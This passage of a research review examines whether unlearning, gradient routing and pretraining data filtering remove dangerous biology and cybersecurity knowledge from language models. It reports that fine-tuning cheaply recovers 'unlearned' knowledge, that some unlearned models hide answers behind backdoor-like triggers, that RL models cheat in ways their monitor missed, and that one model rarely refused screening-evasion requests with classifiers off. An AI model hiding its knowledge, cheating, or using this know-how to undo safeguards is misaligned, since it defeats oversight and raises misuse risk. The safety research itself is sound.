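The developer must also decide before training what counts as a source. Ghosal and colleagues tested only models with a billion weights and left requests that cut across sources as an open problem. A world of invented biographies would be a good further test, because each person could be a source and the experimenter could hold out individual birthdays.

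### Labeling errors with a pattern

In the forest, Spanish and GRAM experiments, the missing labels were chosen at random, so the labeled stories were representative of the unlabeled ones. This is the easiest case for absorption. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole kind of document, such as discussions of viruses in slang or in another language. The designated weights might never learn to handle that kind, leaving the rest of the network to learn it.

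Some evidence suggests that confinement can work with narrower labels. Cloud and colleagues trained a larger model, with 700 million weights, and directed the learning from 20 words or parts of words, such as "virus" and "genome", to designated neurons. They deleted those neurons, repaired the model with ordinary text and then fine-tuned it on two examples about biology. Its loss on biology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on ordinary web text was only 0.032 higher. Excluding the 20 words from the calculation reduced the biology increase only to 0.171, so the effect extended beyond the labeled words. However, they had no comparison model that was never taught biology, so it is unclear how large a difference complete removal would have made.

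Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that confinement also removed kinds of cheating their monitor never flagged. But these were behaviors the models learned through reward, not knowledge from pretraining.

An experimenter could test this directly with the Spanish stories by leaving every story about animals unlabeled, labeling all the others, and comparing the resulting model with one that had the same number of labels missing at random. If the masked model still knew the Spanish words for animals, or relearned them faster than a model that was never taught them, then tests with random labeling errors would have overstated how well the method works.

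### From predicting text to using knowledge

Shilov et al. and Roland et al. judged their models by loss, partly because small models can't do the tasks that matter. A model with 254 million weights can't troubleshoot a laboratory procedure whether or not it has read about biology. Rathi and Radford's exam results make it more likely that a high loss reflects missing knowledge, but those results are for filtered models. A confined model has read the target text, and the deletion might leave knowledge that barely affects the loss but helps the model answer a question. Asking about individual invented facts would reveal such knowledge even in a small model.

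Developers also train their models to follow instructions before releasing them, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this training would strengthen or weaken the separation that GRAM creates. If the instruction data contains restricted material, the shared weights could learn it then. If the modules are switched on during this training, the shared weights might come to depend on them. Ghosal and colleagues also leave later training as an open question. Filtering is simpler in this respect, and Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so.

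Better labels and larger experiments may not solve the problem of overlapping knowledge. If a module held everything someone would need to build a biological weapon, deleting it would also remove much of ordinary biology, while a smaller module would leave some of the dangerous knowledge in the shared weights. Anthropic says some knowledge may be too entangled for any method, including filtering, to separate cleanly. Synthetic worlds could show where separation starts to fail. An experimenter could train models in which a restricted skill shares none, a quarter, half or all of its steps with a permitted one, then delete the restricted skill and measure how much of the permitted one survives in each.

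## Whether toy results hold in full-size models

Most networks trained from scratch on synthetic worlds have fewer than a billion weights and contain little knowledge beyond the invented material, so their behavior can only predict how the models people use will behave. Researchers have checked several of these predictions on larger models trained on real data. The discouraging results about unlearning have mostly held. Filtering has held up much better, although undoing it can still take little effort.

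### Ten harmless examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning differs from training a model to refuse. They used Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, and compared two unlearned versions with one trained to refuse questions about hazardous topics. They then fine-tuned each on ten examples from the retain set, which doesn't overlap with the hazardous material. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

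| Version of Zephyr | Before fine-tuning | After ten retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Trained to refuse | 27.9% | 57.0% |

With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered fully. The similar figure of 62.4% mentioned earlier was for an RMU model trained on five examples of forget-set text. The retain-set result is therefore better evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights, although there was no comparison with a Zephyr model that had never been taught it.

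Small networks had behaved the same way. Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers could again recognize photographs they had been made to forget after training on retained ones, and Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning had added only a thin wrapper over an intact skill. Łucki and colleagues likewise traced part of the effect of unlearning to a small share of Zephyr's weights, 0.9% for RMU and 2.0% for NPO.

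### Inside 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material. In the usual test, a model chooses a letter from A to D, and some of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), reports that in 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

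Feng and colleagues had found the opposite pattern after fine-tuning attacks, when letter scores recovered but scores based on answer text did not. Neither format is always more sensitive, so a test needs both.

There is no never-taught model to compare with the count of 14, and some of the questions are easy to guess. Sondej and Yang, who developed the unlearning method CIR, found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which fine-tuning had raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. Questions that the original model answered correctly are probably also easier to guess, so a model that knew nothing about the subject might rank the right answer first on well over a quarter of them.

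The evidence from inside the models doesn't depend on that count. Shone and Dunlap found two ways in which unlearning had hidden the answers:

- In some models, unlearning had created something like a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular kind of input sets off. Text about computer security triggered a disturbance that scrambled the model's later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way.
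- In others, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and then push it down shortly before the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR did this.

Earlier results in small networks closely matched the second kind. Jain and colleagues' models gave the wrong number of a's but still computed the right one internally, and gradient ascent barely changed the clauses it was meant to erase in Kodama and colleagues' logic networks. The backdoor kind resembles a password lock in reverse, because the cue switches the skill off instead of on. Łucki and colleagues had described RMU as adding noise once it detects a hazardous subject, and Peleg and colleagues' RMU model reacted to every capitalized "Challenger".

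One earlier measurement had suggested the opposite. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from Zephyr's intermediate layers, even the best layer was right only 31.8% of the time after RMU and 38.6% after NPO. They may have found so little because they looked only for the letters A to D, on biology questions.

The right answer did not usually rank first in the other nine models. A disturbance strong enough to scramble the computation would have the same effect, so this result isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed.

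### Models that never read the material

Results from toy worlds also suggested that a model trained without the target knowledge would resist fine-tuning far longer than an unlearned one. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, models trained on filtered data needed about seven times as many tokens to learn biology as a model unlearned with RMU needed to relearn it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The weak filter did the same for all but the last 50 billion tokens, where a classifier could restore flagged documents that seemed harmless. Filtering with both the list and the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used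 for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers from the WMDP forget set. Two runs updated all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted these attacks throughout. Compared with models treated after pretraining with Circuit Breakers, alone or combined with training against disturbances to the activations, they reported that filtering did better by more than a factor of ten.

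Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Filtering also did not visibly reduce general ability, as measured by three language benchmarks and the parts of MMLU unrelated to biology.

Before any attack, however, Circuit Breakers did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did better when the models had to judge answers without seeing a list of options. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice test, without fine-tuning the models, would have picked Circuit Breakers, the less durable defense.

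The experiment has three limitations. All the fine-tuning attacks used the same learning rate, and a search over settings might have recovered more knowledge. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the biology questions, so it had limited knowledge to lose. None of the models had learned to follow instructions.

Filtering's success also seems limited to knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, filtering out toxic and otherwise harmful text did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge. Researchers can therefore use worlds of invented facts to predict how well filtering removes facts, but can learn little from them about its effect on behavior.

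### What it costs to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing if the attacker already has a suitable dataset (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026).

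Researchers directly measured how much filtering training data reduces performance in models that learn to predict missing amino acids in proteins, much as a language model predicts words. They trained the models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and removed viral proteins from the training data of some. For every size they also trained an unfiltered model of the same design, so they could tell exactly how much performance the filtered models had lost and when they had regained it.

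Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, the computing cost between $47 and $79.

The two studies may not contradict each other. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, the largest protein model needed roughly a billion tokens to recover, about three times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. The comparison is loose because a token is an amino acid in the protein study and a piece of text in the other.

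A perfectly filtered model has no hidden knowledge of the material, so undoing the filter takes as much training as teaching the material for the first time. Removing knowledge from the weights cannot make relearning take more training than that.

An attacker also needs the data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous text might be harder to assemble. Protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public, so the same filter could offer real protection in one field and very little in another.

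It isn't clear whether better learners are easier to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models improved faster with each step, but they started further behind their unfiltered counterparts and needed more tokens overall. Rathi and Radford found a different trend in language models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes.

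### What toy worlds leave out

Models use many of the same weights and neurons to produce different real facts. Sondej and Yang calculated that the weight change that would make a model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" would also make it unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the model toward the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove knowledge of hacking would also affect an answer about the Bible.

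Sondej and Yang think this overlap is the main reason unlearning is so easy to reverse, because fine-tuning on almost any related text repairs the shared knowledge that unlearning damaged. In their experiments, unlearning that raised the loss on ordinary text by as little as 0.1% could be vulnerable to this repair.

They designed CIR to avoid this damage, and it is the best candidate for an exception to the rule that unlearning only hides real knowledge. They unlearned WMDP facts in Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned it on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. After this attack, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers for biology, and 30 times as much for computer security. These ratios are so large partly because Circuit Breakers barely lowered accuracy. The biology test set also seems to have had only about 22 questions. As with Xiao and colleagues' extension of the method,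 the facts may still be in the weights, but separated well enough that relearning some doesn't restore others.

Nobody can list everything that counts as "biology useful for a weapon", so a model could lose the answer to every WMDP question and still retain other dangerous knowledge.

The lack of an exact never-taught model is harder to work around. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. An earlier study showed that fine-tuning on excluded genomes improved some of Evo 2's abilities. But as Maiwald and colleagues note, we don't know how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so we can't tell how much of the filter's effect remained.

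Their own results show how much the conclusion can change when the comparison model gets the same training. They fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of nonviral proteins, then tested how well it predicted the effects of mutations in viral ones. Its score rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so the gap between the two narrowed only from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by roughly a fifth.

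### Does failure in a toy world settle the matter?

The usual reply to these difficulties is that if a method fails on a few invented facts, it is unlikely to remove entangled knowledge from a large model. If so, toy worlds would help rule methods out, even if they can't show that a method works. Several methods now have results at both scales.

| Method | In a toy world | In a larger model trained on real text |
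|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Erased rules often returned after training on other rules | Models seemed to form the right answer and then suppress it |
| Gradient difference | Invented birthdays did not clearly return | Most real facts returned |
| UNDO with heavy damage | Skills returned about as slowly as in a never-taught model | Gemma-2-2B did not recover from the damage |
| Filtering | Resisted relearning when the labels were complete | Resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning |

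The results for gradient difference and UNDO support the view that success in a toy world is weak evidence that a method will work in a full-size model. However, the invented birthdays were learned through fine-tuning, and the damaged Gemma model had little training in which to recover.

No method in the table failed in a toy world and then worked in a larger model. However, researchers have little reason to spend money on scaling up a method that has already failed, so the published record would contain few such cases even if many of these methods would work in larger models.

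In the protein models, filtering significantly reduced the ability to predict the effects of viral mutations only at 650 million and 3 billion weights. An experimenter who had stopped at 150 million would have found no significant effect and might have concluded that the filter didn't work for this task. The small models had probably learned too little about viral mutations for filtering to remove much. As model size increased, the unfiltered models improved on the task much faster than the filtered ones.

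Removing knowledge can also be harder in toy worlds than in reality. A small network has few spare weights, so removing one skill may damage others more than it would in a large model. In Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment, leakage fell as the models grew. In models with 5 billion weights, GRAM's modules still separated knowledge about as well as filtering did. Facts written from the same template may also be harder to separate than real facts that appear in varied text.

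A failure in a toy world counts against a method only if the cause of the failure would also be present in a larger model. Gradient ascent fails because it can lower the probability of an answer without changing much of the mechanism that produces it, and this is no harder in a larger network. If a method fails because the network has too few neurons or never learned the skill properly, the experimenter should repeat the test at several sizes before rejecting the method.

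### Restricted knowledge in released models

Developers have already filtered the pretraining data of several models, including the language models Llama 3 and Gemma 3, the protein model ESM3-open, and Evo 2, according to Maiwald and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. Yet Maiwald and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no one had tested whether filtering resists fine-tuning in biological models.

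The best-documented case among language models is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology from the pretraining data with filters made for GPT-4o. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

Before the release, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. It used reward training on biological threat tasks, with access to a web browser, and separately trained the model on computer security challenges. The resulting models still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model the company had rated below its "High" risk level for biology. METR (2025), an outside evaluator, reviewed the plans and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent.

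This attack is more realistic than those in most academic studies, and it shows how dangerous the released model could become. It doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because a version of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data might have scored no higher, and a model with a browser can look up facts missing from its weights.

The strongest closed models seem to rely on controlling access. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's newest model remained highly capable in biology. SecureBio tested several versions, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. An early version with its external classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all the requests. A developer can make such corrections as long as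 it keeps the weights private.

Users of open-weight models can remove outside filters, so some developers train the model itself to behave more safely. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (December 2026) described using further training to make NVIDIA's Nemotron models safer in four areas of risk to businesses. Such protection may be fragile, since training on ten harmless examples undid most of it in Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained Zephyr. A company that fine-tunes a hardened model on its own documents should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards.
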